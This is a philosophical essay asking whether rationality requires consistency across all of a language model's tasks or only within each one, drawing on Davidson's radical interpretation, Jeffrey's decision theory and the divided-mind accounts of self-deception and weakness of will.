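# Does calling a model rational require consistency everywhere, or only within a task?

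## The question and the notions it uses

Calling an agent rational means explaining what it says or does by beliefs, aims and inferences that would make it reasonable. A woman takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. Such explanations require the agent's attitudes to fit together to some degree. If she believed just as firmly that it would not rain, her belief about rain would no longer explain the umbrella. Philosophers disagree about how widely an agent's attitudes must fit together. Donald Davidson argued that an agent must be largely consistent across everything it believes and says, while others think its reasoning only needs to be consistent within each task. The question now also arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because their answers can be consistent within one task but conflict with their answers in another.

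Suppose a language model has the same weather data for a town in two separate tasks. In a forecasting task, it puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.7. In a planning task, where someone wants to know whether to hold a party outdoors, it puts the chance of a dry day tomorrow, meaning one with no rain, at 0.5.

| | Rain | Dry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting task | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Planning task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
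| Rain from the forecast, dry from the plan | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Within each task the numbers obey the rules of probability. Across the two they don't. Does this model reason rationally?

The example is invented, but the size of the gap is realistic. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to 1. It measured violations of 0.122 and 0.293 for the same open-weight model, depending on how the probabilities were read off. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes systematic deviations of the same kind in GPT-4 and notes that they resemble those in human judgments.

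A task here is a bounded stretch of reasoning with its own question, materials and standard of success. The forecast succeeds if its probabilities turn out accurate over many days, and the plan succeeds if the party goes well, taking into account how bad a soaking would be. A cross-task inconsistency is a conflict between answers given in different tasks, each of which may be internally consistent. It matters how finely we divide reasoning into tasks. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, warns that a theorist who may assign a different set of beliefs to every small piece of behaviour can "explain" any behaviour. If giving the probability of rain and giving the probability of no rain counted as two tasks within one forecast, those probabilities could never conflict within a task.

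### Belief, credence and how they fit together

A belief is an attitude towards a proposition, which is something true or false. Ludwig separates the attitude from its content in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*. For example, a patient may both believe and want that she will get well, and these are two attitudes with the same content. Belief differs from other attitudes in its standard of correctness, which is truth. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant. There is nothing wrong with imagining this if it is false, but a false belief that one is the head chef is defective for that reason alone.

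Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is that strength expressed as a number between 0 and 1, so a person who is 80% confident that the train will be late has a credence of 0.8 that it will be. A credence differs from a belief about chances. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, someone can be 99% confident that Paris is in France without believing there is a 99% chance that it is there. The figures in the rain example could be read either way, but from here on they are credences. Reading them as beliefs about chances would still leave a conflict, because the model would hold two incompatible beliefs about the same chance.

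Beliefs are logically consistent if they could all be true together. The simplest inconsistency is between two beliefs, such as that Paris is in France and that it is not. Often an inconsistency involves more than two. Someone may believe that the meeting is on Tuesday, that Tuesday is the fourth, and that the meeting is on the fifth; any two of these could be true together, but not all three. An inconsistency does not by itself make a person irrational. Ludwig's example is the logician Gottlob Frege, whose axioms for arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent. The flaw was hard to find, and nobody considers Frege less rational for missing it.

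Probabilistic coherence is the matching requirement on credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* states it as three rules for a finite list of possibilities of which exactly one holds. No credence is negative; the credences in the possibilities sum to 1; and the credence in any proposition equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.3 to a dry day, 0.5 to light rain and 0.2 to heavy rain. Her credence in rain must then be 0.7. It follows that for any proposition p,

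credence in not-p = 1 − credence in p.

One standard argument for the rules is that an agent who breaks them will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. The rain model satisfies the rules within each task, but its credences of 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for dry cannot both belong to one coherent set. A check for logical contradictions alone would miss this, because the model never output a statement that it will rain or that it won't.

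Preferences can also conflict. Someone might prefer the coast to the hills, the hills to the city, and the city to the coast. Ludwig describes the usual objection to such circular preferences, which is that she could be led to pay a penny for each swap until she was back where she started with less money. Each swap would look sensible to her, and one swap on its own would not reveal the fault.

### Conflict at a time, change over time

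Synchronic norms govern how attitudes fit together at one moment, and diachronic norms govern how they should change over time. A forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.7 at breakfast and lower at noon has done nothing wrong if she learned something in between. The usual rule for such changes is conditionalization, which sets the credence in every possibility ruled out by the new evidence to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1. If the forecaster starts with 0.3 for a dry day, 0.5 for light rain and 0.2 for heavy rain, and then learns that heavy rain is impossible, the 0.2 goes to zero. Dividing the other two figures by 0.8 gives 0.375 for a dry day and 0.625 for light rain. Her credence in rain has fallen from 0.7 to 0.625, and she has been coherent throughout.

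This defence doesn't apply to the rain model, because it had the same data in both tasks. Nor does it matter that the model did the tasks one after the other. As Egan sets the problem up, an agent's dispositions count as well as what it does at a given moment. Before anyone set either task, the model was already disposed to answer 0.7 for rain to one request and 0.5 for dry to the other, so the conflict existed at a single time even though the two answers came at different times.

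### Irrational and arational

"Rational" is sometimes just a term of approval for a system that does its job. Hofweber and colleagues set this thin sense aside in favour of one that depends on the internal states behind the behaviour, and the dispute over scope is about this fuller sense. Something can fail to be rational in this sense in two ways. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she violates norms of rationality that apply to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no such norms apply to it.

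The rain model could be irrational or merely inaccurate. If its outputs are more like readings than beliefs, the mismatch is like a disagreement between two thermometers on the same wall, where at least one reading is wrong but neither thermometer is irrational. Calling the model irrational requires that it have beliefs or credences and that norms of coherence apply to them.

### The two requirements

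The bounded requirement is that the attitudes an agent uses within each task must be consistent and coherent with one another, though they may vary between tasks. The global requirement is that the agent must draw on one consistent and coherent set of attitudes in every task. The global requirement is stronger, because any agent that meets it also meets the bounded one, while the rain model shows that an agent can meet the bounded requirement without meeting the global one.

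Egan's earlier paper *Seeing and believing* (2008) describes the global ideal that philosophers often build into their models. The agent has a single body of beliefs that is consistent, contains everything that follows from it, and guides all the agent's deliberate actions all the time. In models that use credences instead of full beliefs, a single coherent distribution guides those actions. Egan thinks that real people fall well short of this ideal and that their beliefs are divided into fragments, each of which is consistent and guides behaviour only in some situations.

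Davidson's own requirement is global in its reach but not perfectionist. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* presents him as holding attributions of belief to consistency "with respect to the totality of one's actions and utterances", and adds that any set of beliefs must "largely" satisfy the norms. Grigoriadou (2009), in *A Momentary Lapse Of Reason*, quotes a similar qualification from Davidson himself, who has the interpreter assume that a speaker's beliefs are consistent "up to a point at least". (She also reads his work after 1984 as moving, at least seemingly, towards a more local view.)

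Scope and strictness are separate matters. One can demand perfect coherence within each task and none across tasks, or moderate coherence everywhere. The rain model meets the bounded requirement and fails the perfect global ideal. We can't tell from one pair of numbers whether it meets the "largely" version, because that depends on how the rest of its answers fit together.

### Three questions about rationality

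Much of the argument over scope goes wrong because people confuse three questions: what an agent must be like to have beliefs at all, what it ought to be like, and what we can conclude about it from a test score.

Ludwig defends what he calls the majority view about having beliefs, which is that beliefs and desires occur only in largely rational patterns. Part of his evidence is a thought experiment in which an agent's outlook gradually becomes more incoherent, and it becomes less and less clear that there is still an agent. He doesn't claim a sharp cutoff, since "agent" is vague. Davidson also argues that having beliefs requires large-scale consistency.

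The standard for what an agent ought to be like must be more demanding than the standard for having beliefs at all, or nobody could be irrational. If having beliefs required full consistency, a person who contradicted herself would have no beliefs, rather than being a believer who had made a mistake. Ludwig accordingly treats consistency in all one's beliefs as a goal of ideal rationality and large-scale coherence as a condition on thinking.

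Hofweber and colleagues similarly separate three questions about language models: whether a model has states such as beliefs, whether coherence norms apply to those states, and whether the model meets those norms. A test could directly settle only the third, and even there a score may be good or poor evidence about the model's reasoning.

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before anyone tested language models. In one version of the selection task, an experiment on reasoning with "if", subjects see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must turn over as few cards as possible to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its other side. The right cards are E and 4, since an even number behind the E or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Many college students turn E and 5. Some psychologists took such results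 to show that people are irrational. Ludwig replies that subjects may have heard the rule as also implying its converse, which would give them a reason to turn the 5, and that inattention could explain why they leave the 4. They see the mistake when someone explains it. A wrong answer (performance) therefore need not show that a subject lacks the ability to reason correctly (competence). To identify a mistake, the experimenters also had to credit subjects with a good deal of rationality, by assuming that they understood the instructions, wanted to follow them and acted accordingly.

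Scores also have a scope. *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents* (2024), a survey of AI systems, lists logical consistency as a necessary condition for a rational agent. Its definition of consistency covers both avoiding self-contradiction in reasoning and making the same decision across equivalent versions of a problem. A grader can look for self-contradiction in a single transcript but needs at least two to see whether the decision stays the same. The rain model could get full marks for coherence on both the forecasting task and the planning task, and the two scores, even together, would not reflect the 1.2.

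Someone can therefore answer "bounded" to one of these questions and "global" to another. If she says "bounded" about having beliefs and "global" about what an agent ought to be like, then the rain model has credences in each task, because the 0.7 explains its forecast and the 0.5 explains its advice about the party, but it is at fault for not making them consistent. Egan leaves room for this view. He argues that some behaviour makes sense only if we attribute divided beliefs, and he treats the evaluation of divided believers as a further problem. A follower of Davidson can hold the opposite combination, requiring large-scale consistency before attributing any beliefs but denying that an agent who meets that requirement must find and resolve every remaining conflict, given the effort involved. On either view, a score on the forecasting task alone supports only a bounded conclusion.

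The answers are not fully independent, though. If having beliefs requires large-scale consistency, there is a limit to how badly a believer can fail the global norm. A single gap of 0.2 would be a lapse. But if the model's numbers shifted from task to task on every subject, then on the global view of having beliefs it would have no beliefs for the norm to govern, so it would be arational rather than irrational. On the bounded view, it could still have beliefs within each task, and it would be irrational if the norm is global.

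## Davidson's argument that having beliefs requires large-scale consistency

Davidson's argument starts from a thought experiment in which an interpreter meets a speaker whose language she doesn't know and must work out what he means, believes and wants from his behaviour alone. Davidson (2004), in his essay collection *Problems of Rationality*, calls this radical interpretation because the interpreter starts with no knowledge of the speaker's attitudes. Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky objected that linguists and children don't learn languages this way. Davidson replied that he had never claimed they did. He wanted to know what makes thought and speech intelligible to others at all. If an interpreter could succeed only by assuming certain things about the speaker, those things are plausibly part of what it is to have beliefs and speak a language.

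### Radical interpretation

The interpreter may use only evidence she can recognise before she understands the speaker. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes this evidence as the sentences the speaker holds true, or prefers true, and the circumstances in which the speaker does so. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, so Davidson isn't trying to derive meaning from movements and noises alone. But we can often tell that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. For example, a listener who knows no German can still tell that a woman who keeps insisting "Es regnet" takes the sentence to be true.

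Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. An interpreter who knew one could infer the other, but the interpreter knows neither. Suppose the speaker holds "Es regnet" true whenever it is raining nearby. Two interpretations fit these observations. The sentence could mean that it is raining, in which case the speaker has true beliefs about the weather, or it could mean that the sun is shining, in which case the speaker has a false belief every time.

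Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must find an agent largely consistent and largely right in order to assign it any beliefs. Ludwig divides this principle into two parts. The Principle of Correspondence tells the interpreter to assume that the speaker's beliefs about her surroundings are mostly true, which rules out the sunshine translation. The Principle of Coherence tells the interpreter to find the speaker largely rational. If the speaker seems to hold both "Es regnet" and "Es regnet nicht" true at once, the interpreter should suspect the translation of "nicht" before concluding that the speaker is contradicting herself.

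The interpreter wants a theory that gives the condition under which each sentence of the language is true. It would entail, for example, that "Es regnet", said at a certain time and place, is true if and only if it is raining then and there. Because a speaker can produce endlessly many sentences, the theory must derive these results from a limited stock of words and ways of combining them. The interpreter begins with sentences that the speaker accepts or rejects as the speaker's surroundings change, and pairs each with the condition that prompts it. She then works out what the individual words contribute and tests the result on new sentences. In Grigoriadou's reconstruction, which partly follows one by David Lewis, she has to repeat the process several times, because a better idea of what the speaker wants may require her to revise earlier translations. Finally, she checks her results against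 other members of the speaker's community.

Davidson defends the two parts of charity differently. He bases Coherence on what it is to be an agent at all. He bases Correspondence on the public nature of language, arguing that if speakers can communicate, then evidence open to anyone must be enough to interpret them. Ludwig replies that this is not enough, because communication requires only that a speaker be interpretable by someone with similar beliefs and a similarly expressive language, whereas Davidson needs every speaker to be correctly interpretable by any possible speaker in any circumstances. Another objection is that a person whom Descartes's demon deceives about everything around her seems able to reason perfectly with mostly false beliefs. These are serious objections to Correspondence, but consistency comes under Coherence, so Davidson could be wrong about Correspondence and still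 be right about the scope of consistency.

### The Unified Theory

Davidson came to think that holding a sentence true was too crude an attitude to start from, because it is all or nothing. What a sentence means depends partly on how strongly the speaker takes other sentences to support it. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980), he therefore started from the attitude of preferring one sentence true rather than another. The interpreter is meant to work out the speaker's credences, desires and meanings together from these preferences and the events that cause them.

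Davidson modeled his approach on decision theory, which faces a similar problem. A choice depends both on how likely the agent thinks the outcomes are and on how much she values them, but an observer sees only the choice. Frank Ramsey solved this by first finding a proposition that the agent thinks exactly as likely as its negation. Bets built on that proposition can be used to measure her values and then her other credences. Davidson couldn't use this method, because an interpreter can't tell that a sentence describes a bet without already understanding much of the language. He turned instead to Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which assigns a credence and a desirability to each proposition and doesn't need bets. Davidson applied it to sentences whose meaning the interpreter doesn't yet know.

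Jeffrey's axiom covers any two sentences s and t for which the agent has no credence in both being true and some credence in at least one being true:

des(s or t) = [des(s) × prob(s) + des(t) × prob(t)] / [prob(s) + prob(t)]

Here prob is the agent's credence and des is how desirable she finds the sentence's being true. The desirability of "s or t" is thus an average of the two desirabilities, weighted by credence. Now let t be the negation of s. "s or not-s" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens, and the two credences sum to 1. Jeffrey gives tautologies a desirability of 0, since nobody gains from the truth of something that was bound to be true. The axiom becomes

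0 = des(s) × prob(s) + des(not-s) × prob(not-s).

An average of two positive or two negative numbers can't be zero, so a rational agent cannot prefer both a sentence and its negation to a tautology, or prefer a tautology to both.

This rule is about preferences alone, so the interpreter can use it before she understands any of the speaker's words. Davidson has her look for the Sheffer stroke, a connective written s|t that means "not both s and t". Every other truth-functional connective, such as "and" or "or", can be defined from it. For example, s|s means not-s. The stroke also yields a tautology, (t|u)|((t|u)|(t|u)), which denies that t|u and its negation are both true. The interpreter takes an unknown word that joins pairs of sentences and uses it to build what would be the negation and the tautology if the word were the stroke. She then checks whether the speaker's preferences obey the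 rule.

Suppose the word really means "and". The supposed negation of s is then "s and s", which is just s, and the supposed tautology reduces to "t and u". The rule then requires a speaker who prefers s to "t and u" to find "t and u" at least as desirable as s, which is impossible. "Or" fails for the same reason. Davidson adds that the supposed negations must not all be equally desirable, which excludes a word that turns every pair of sentences into a tautology. He holds that only the stroke passes the whole test. The sign for "not" is then whichever one, when applied to any sentence s, always produces a sentence as desirable as s|s.

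Credences come next. Solving the last equation for the credence in s gives

prob(s) = des(not-s) / [des(not-s) − des(s)].

If a host assigns rain tomorrow a desirability of −3 and no rain a desirability of 7, her credence in rain is 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.7. If she assigned no rain a desirability of only 3, her credence in rain would be 0.5. This makes sense because a host who expects rain would find a dry day much better than she expected, and rain only slightly worse.

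The interpreter can't observe these numbers, but she can observe which sentences the speaker prefers and build the scale from those comparisons. Suppose the speaker finds two sentences equally desirable, and both more desirable than a tautology, but prefers the negation of the first to the negation of the second. The speaker's credence in the first must then be lower. If both sentences had a desirability of 2, and their negations had desirabilities of −2 and −8, the speaker's credences would be 0.5 and 0.8. With enough sentences, comparisons like this yield credences and desirabilities for all of them. Jeffrey's theory still allows different pairs of scales to fit the same preferences. This didn't trouble Davidson, who expected the same indeterminacy in translation, where an interpreter can offset a change in the meanings she assigns with a change in the beliefs she attributes.

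So far the interpreter knows how strongly the speaker believes each sentence, but the connectives are the only words she understands. To find out what the sentences mean, she watches what makes the credences change. If the speaker's credence in a sentence is high when the coffee is ready and low when it isn't, the sentence probably means that the coffee is ready. For sentences further from observation, she looks at conditional credences, which show what the speaker counts as evidence for what. She can also use the speaker's inferences. If a speaker who accepts sentences of the forms "a = b" and "Fa" also accepts "Fb", the sign between "a" and "b" probably means identity.

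Davidson concedes in *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?* (1995) that real speakers don't fit this theory exactly. The formal theory is true only of perfect logicians and leaves no room for inconsistency. Suppose a speaker gives a sentence a desirability of 2 and its negation 4, so that she prefers both to a tautology. The formula puts her credence in the sentence at 4 / (4 − 2) = 2, which is impossible. If the theory is applied strictly, one such lapse would also keep the interpreter from identifying "not", because the test for the stroke covers every sentence. An actual interpreter has to discount the lapse or revise her translation. The derivation therefore shows that the interpreter relies on consistency to get from preferences to beliefs, but it doesn't show how much inconsistency she could tolerate.

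### The argument in premises

Davidson's wider argument doesn't depend on the details of this calculation. It runs as follows:

1. What makes a belief the belief it is, and not some other, is its content.
2. A belief has its content only through its relations to other attitudes.
3. Those relations are largely relations of logic, evidence and choice.
4. So where these relations break down on a large scale, there are no beliefs left to attribute.

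*Incoherence and Irrationality* (1985) gives the example of someone who fetches an umbrella because she believes that it is about to rain. If she also believes that whenever it rains it pours, she will expect it to pour. Davidson argues that a state with no tendency to produce such effects would have little claim to be the belief that it is about to rain.

Hardly anyone would deny the first premise, but philosophers disagree about what gives a belief its content. According to Davidson, Fodor thought that a serious theory of meaning must tie meanings in a lawlike way to specific brain states. If that were possible, we might identify a belief without considering the believer's other beliefs. Davidson replied that content also depends on the believer's history with things outside her, a view known as externalism. Two people could be in the same relevant bodily state while only one of them is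 thinking of our moon, because only she has had any contact with it. He thought that, for the same reason, a computer's typed answers couldn't show whether it meant anything by them. But this reply weakens his second premise, because the more causal links to the world fix a belief's content, the less its relations to other beliefs have to. A belief with a firm causal link might keep its content despite considerable inconsistency elsewhere.

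But causal links don't settle everything. In *What Thought Requires* (2001), Davidson imagines a learner who says "That's a cow" in front of a bull. She may be misapplying the concept of a cow, or correctly applying a concept that covers both cows and bulls. We can't tell which from her use of that one sentence. It helps to find out whether she also accepts "That's an udder" in front of cows but not bulls. So at least some relations to other beliefs are needed to settle which concept she is using.

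The most important question about the argument is how many other beliefs a belief requires. Ludwig's example is the belief that there is a gun in the desk drawer. We wouldn't attribute it to someone who didn't also believe that guns fire bullets, that desks are solid and that drawers open. The belief requires many others like these, but they are all closely related to it, and nothing in the example suggests that it also depends on what the person thinks about inflation or a cousin's marriage. Fodor, who with Ernest Lepore questioned whether radical interpretation was possible, rejected most forms of holism about language. One can agree with them that a belief doesn't depend on all of a person's other beliefs and still accept that it depends on some of them.

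Davidson supports the wider claim by comparing interpretation with measurement. He says we can't assign a meaning to one isolated sentence any more than we can assign a weight to one isolated object. Measuring length assumes that if a is longer than b and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c, and one real exception would make the theory of length false. The comparison shows that we have to assign contents together, as a system. But it would require too much consistency, because it would rule out even a single exception, and Davidson allows people many.

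The overlap between neighbourhoods is a better case for a wide requirement, but it doesn't guarantee consistency across a chain of them. Beliefs about the desk share the concept of a solid object with beliefs about tables and walls, and those beliefs connect with others. Yet a person's beliefs about desks may fit with her beliefs about building materials, and those with her beliefs about physics, while one of her beliefs about physics contradicts one about desks. The second premise therefore supports dense consistency within a neighbourhood and some stability in the concepts that neighbourhoods share, but not consistency among all of an agent's attitudes.

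Even this local version doesn't support dividing beliefs by task, because neighbourhoods follow subject matter. In the rain example, the forecasting task and the planning task are both about tomorrow's weather in one town, so the credences of 0.7 and 0.5 belong to the same neighbourhood. A philosopher who accepts only local holism still has a reason to want them to be consistent.

The third premise faces a different challenge: content may depend on whatever inferences a thinker tends to make, good or bad. Stephen Stich, following Christopher Cherniak, imagined people for whom the inferences we find hard are easy, and vice versa. Ludwig doubts that the story is coherent, because these people would need our concepts to draw the complicated inferences, and we don't credit anyone with a concept if she can't recognise the simplest inferences that involve it. This objection is convincing for very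 simple cases. Someone who never inferred "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold" wouldn't have our concept of "and". But the objection applies much less to long arguments, or to premises that come to mind on different occasions.

Richard Grandy proposed a rival to charity in 1973, the principle of humanity. Under this principle, an interpreter attributes beliefs and desires to a speaker so that their relations to each other and to the world are as similar to her own as possible. It differs from charity when a false belief would be more understandable than a true one. Davidson recalls coming home one warm afternoon in Princeton and mistakenly walking into the house next door, a mirror image of his own. When his neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought she was being exceptionally kind, since he believed he was in his own house. When he noticed new furniture, he supposed his wife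 had been rearranging things. An interpreter could easily make sense of these beliefs by asking what she would have thought in his place, but she would struggle if she cared only about attributing true beliefs to him.

The two principles are similar in how they handle errors of fact. Ludwig lists a version of charity that already makes an exception for explicable error, and Davidson gives more weight to agreement about what is openly observable than to agreement about what is hidden. The principles differ more over consistency. Under charity, every inconsistency counts against an interpretation. Under humanity, an interpreter can expect the inconsistencies she is prone to herself, so if people commonly fail to connect what they believe at work with what they believe at home, she should expect that in the speaker too. Humanity seems the better policy for interpreting people, and it weakens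 the third premise, because the relations that fix content are then only partly those of good reasoning, though they still have to include a lot of it. Davidson's mistake, for example, is understandable because he reasoned sensibly from the false assumption that he was at home.

Someone might accept all three premises but object that they show only when we can find beliefs, not when beliefs exist. Perhaps a thoroughly incoherent creature has beliefs that no interpreter could identify. Ludwig answers that we use the concept of belief to make systematic sense of what agents do, so there is no point in supposing that a creature has beliefs that make no sense of anything it does. The premises support this answer more directly than an appeal to interpreters could, because if relations to other attitudes partly make up a belief's content, a creature without those relations lacks the content, whether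 or not anyone tries to interpret it. But the conclusion can be no broader than the premises. If each belief depends only on closely related attitudes, a breakdown of consistency in one area destroys the beliefs in that area and may leave the others intact.

### How much Davidson demands

Davidson demands less consistency than his formal theory might suggest. In *Incoherence and Irrationality*, he says there is no definite list of basic principles of rationality, though his examples include elementary logic, the principles of decision theory and the rule that one should believe what one's total evidence supports. A creature with beliefs must comply with such principles most of the time, but it isn't settled in advance which departures we can understand or how large they can be. We make sense of a failure against a background of rational thought, and which failures we can understand depends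 on that background.

Davidson's example of a choice between houses shows how he treats a local failure of consistency. Three houses rent for $1,000, $800 and $600 a month, and the more expensive ones are larger. You prefer the large house to the medium one, and the medium one to the small one, because the extra cost is modest each time. But you prefer the small house to the large one, because the extra cost is considerable. When Davidson points out that this is inconsistent, you reply that these are his standards and not yours. He thinks his mistake was to ask you to accept the standards at all. Nobody who has preferences is in a position to reject them, because having preferences involves mostly conforming to them. Your circular preferences therefore break your own standards, but he doesn't conclude that you have no preferences among houses.

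Davidson holds that nobody can believe an obvious contradiction of the form "p and not-p" while recognising that it has that form. But a person can believe p and also believe not-p if she fails to put the two together, and this led him to suppose that the mind has partly separate compartments. The conflict in the rain example is the kind he allows, since neither task combines the two credences.

Davidson therefore names no level of inconsistency at which beliefs disappear, so a critic could fairly complain that no finding would ever refute his requirement. He accepts part of this, saying that the more basic a norm is, the less it is an empirical question whether an agent complies with it. In *What Thought Requires* he adds that tests of decision theory seldom show perfect consistency but show few absurd deviations from it. This fits his view but is weak evidence for it, because such tests,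 like the selection task, already presuppose that their subjects are largely rational.

### What one task leaves out

If having beliefs required consistency only within a task, one might expect an interpreter to be able to work one task at a time. Suppose a foreign speaker has the same credences as the rain model, and the interpreter applies the Unified Theory to her forecasting task alone. Given enough of the speaker's preferences among sentences, the interpreter may identify "not" and arrive at the credence of 0.7. But, as with the learner and the bull, the interpreter will have much more trouble finding out what that credence is about. It rises and falls with readings of pressure and cloud, and so would credences in "It will rain", "the streets will be wet" and "the rain gauge will fill". To choose between these, the interpreter would have to know whether the speaker takes an umbrella,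 or what she expects to happen to the ground under an awning, and neither comes up in the forecasting task.

Worse, an interpreter who took each task separately couldn't establish that the two tasks conflict. She might decide that in the forecast "rain" covers even a drizzle, while in the plan "dry" means dry enough for a party. One coherent set of credences then fits both tasks:

| Tomorrow's weather | Credence | "Rain" in the forecast | "Dry" in the plan |
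|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Drizzle | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| Steady rain | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Sum of the rows marked yes | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The original example excluded this by stipulating that a dry day is one with no rain. An interpreter starting from nothing has no such stipulation. She needs a reason to think the words mean the same in both tasks before she can say that two answers conflict, and she can't get that reason from either task alone.

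Defenders of the bounded requirement can reply that an interpreter may use everything the speaker does as evidence for what she means, yet require consistency only within each task. They are right that using evidence from many tasks doesn't by itself require consistency across them. But such evidence helps only if the speaker's attitudes are fairly stable from task to task. If her credence in "it will rain" in one task had nothing to do with her credence in it in any other, combining the tasks would give the interpreter no pattern to attach a meaning to. The Unified Theory therefore supports a good deal of agreement between tasks, though it allows exceptions, and the sum of 1.2 may be one.

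### Prior and passing theories

So far the interpreter has been looking for one lasting theory of what the speaker's words mean. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), Davidson gave up the idea that understanding people depends on having such a theory in advance. His title comes from Sheridan's Mrs Malaprop, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Audiences easily understand her. Davidson considers three common assumptions about literal meanings: that they are systematic, that speaker and hearer share them, and that both learned them beforehand as conventions. He thinks malapropisms cause trouble for the third. Hearers correctly take "epitaphs" to mean epithets, though no convention they have learned gives it that meaning.

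He replaces that assumption with a distinction between two theories that a hearer has in any conversation, which Grigoriadou sets out in detail. The hearer's prior theory is how she is prepared in advance to interpret this speaker, based on what she knows of the speaker's background and past remarks. Her passing theory is how she actually interprets the speaker on this occasion. The speaker, in turn, has a belief about the hearer's prior theory and a passing theory that the speaker intends her to use. Only the passing theories must match for communication to succeed. When someone says "We're all cremated equal", "cremated" has its dictionary meaning in the hearer's prior theory but means "created" in her passing theory. No rule known in advance leads from the prior theory to the passing theory.

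This is a more local view of meaning. Grigoriadou argues that Davidson's view of rationality didn't become more local as well, since revising one's theory of what a person means doesn't give that person a different kind of rationality. She is right, as the malapropism helps to show. The hearer could have kept the dictionary meaning and credited the speaker with an odd opinion about funerals. She revises the meaning because that opinion would fit so badly with everything else she takes him to believe and to be doing in the conversation. Her local change in meaning therefore depends on assuming that his attitudes fit together well beyond this one remark. The dates of Davidson's essays also support Grigoriadou's reading. *Incoherence and Irrationality* appeared a year before the essay on malapropisms, and the essays of 1995 and 2001 still make attributions of belief depend on finding the agent's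 thinking more or less coherent.

Grigoriadou goes further and suggests that if meanings vary from one conversation to the next, no single logic can define what is rational. She acknowledges that Davidson never suggested this. It also doesn't seem to follow, because a hearer can change her interpretation of "cremated" without changing how she interprets "not" and "all".

The later view makes it easier to explain away an apparent conflict between two answers, because the speaker may have used a word differently the second time. But Davidson doesn't think speakers can change what they mean at will. He agrees with Keith Donnellan that a speaker can't intend to mean something by her words unless she believes her audience will take them that way. Someone who puts the chance of a dry day at 0.5 can use "dry" to mean "dry enough for a party" only if she thinks her listener will understand that she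 isn't counting drizzle.

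## Divided minds that are consistent only in parts

Davidson allowed that someone can believe p and also believe not-p if she doesn't combine the two beliefs. He had to allow something like this, because he thought all genuine irrationality involves inconsistency by the agent's own standards, and people are sometimes irrational. If a mind can have parts that are more consistent than the whole, perhaps having beliefs requires consistency only within the parts. Whether that follows depends on what the parts are and how much they share.

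### The partitioned mind

In *Deception and Division* (1986), Davidson discusses a man who is deceiving himself about his hair. The man believes that he is bald, and he believes that he isn't. An interpreter could go wrong here in two ways. She might say that since he believes he isn't bald, he doesn't believe that he is, but then she would contradict her own description of him. Or she might combine the two beliefs and say he believes that he is both bald and not bald. Davidson thinks that nothing anyone could say or do would justify attributing a belief like that. The interpreter therefore has to leave the two beliefs separate. In general,

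believing p and believing not-p does not entail believing (p and not-p).

Davidson's main example is Carlos, who is about to take a driving test. Carlos has failed it twice and his instructor has been discouraging. He knows the examiner and trusts his own charm, but he realises that his evidence as a whole points to failure. The thought of failing again is painful, so he decides he would be better off believing he will pass, and he tries to make himself believe it by dwelling on the good signs and pushing the bad ones into the background. If this works, he believes he will pass while still aware that his evidence favours failure. David Pears suggested that self-deceivers forget, or hide from themselves, how they came to their belief. Davidson replied that such a person would end up in a consistent state of mind, so there might be no moment at which he was irrational. Carlos has to remain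 aware of the bad evidence because his fear of failing sustains the happier belief.

His wish to avoid pain causes the belief and gives him a reason to want it, but it isn't evidence that he will pass. Davidson found this puzzling, because we normally explain a belief by citing the reasons that produced it. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) he pointed out that there is no puzzle when two people are involved. Someone who wants a neighbour to come into her garden grows a beautiful flower there, and the neighbour comes in to look at it. The gardener's wish caused the visit, but it wasn't the neighbour's reason for coming, and he may not have known about it.

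Davidson proposed that the same thing can happen within one person whose mind has parts. Beliefs and desires within a part support one another as reasons, but an attitude in one part can cause an attitude in another without being a reason for it. He uses this to define where one part ends and another begins: "The breakdown of reason-relations defines the boundary of a subdivision." In Carlos's case, the boundary separates the rest of his mind from his own rule that one should believe what the total evidence supports. His wish to avoid accepting what the rule requires causes this separation, but it is not a reason to neglect the rule.

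The parts of a divided mind overlap almost completely. Carlos's two beliefs contradict each other only if they are about the same test, so each needs mostly the same surrounding beliefs about tests, examiners and driving. Davidson adds that the boundaries may be temporary and that Carlos couldn't find them by introspection. They are part of an interpreter's description of him. Davidson also admits that dividing a mind conflicts with the principle of charity, because the division allows for inconsistency, which makes people harder to interpret. He still requires a largely consistent background, so the divided mind is an exception within his global view and doesn't support the claim that consistency within parts is enough.

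### Whether irrationality requires a division

Some critics think even this much division is unnecessary. They focus on weakness of will, which is acting against one's own best judgement. Davidson adapts an example from Freud in which a man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home, he realises that it may be sticking out and could hurt someone. Suppose he judges that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the time and trouble, but he goes back anyway. His wish to move the branch was a reason to go back, though he thought other considerations outweighed it. The wish also led him to ignore his principle of acting on his best judgement, though it gave him no reason to think that principle wrong.

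John Heil objected in 1989 that the divided mind is a needlessly complicated explanation of why people act against their better judgement. His example is a teacher who insults a student although he judges it better not to. Heil's simpler explanation is that a desire can have more power to move us than we think it deserves, so the teacher may rank his desire to insult the student low and still act on it. As Heil reads the divided-mind account, the cause of the teacher's intention would have to include his better judgement and his principle of acting on it, which is odd, since the intention violates both.

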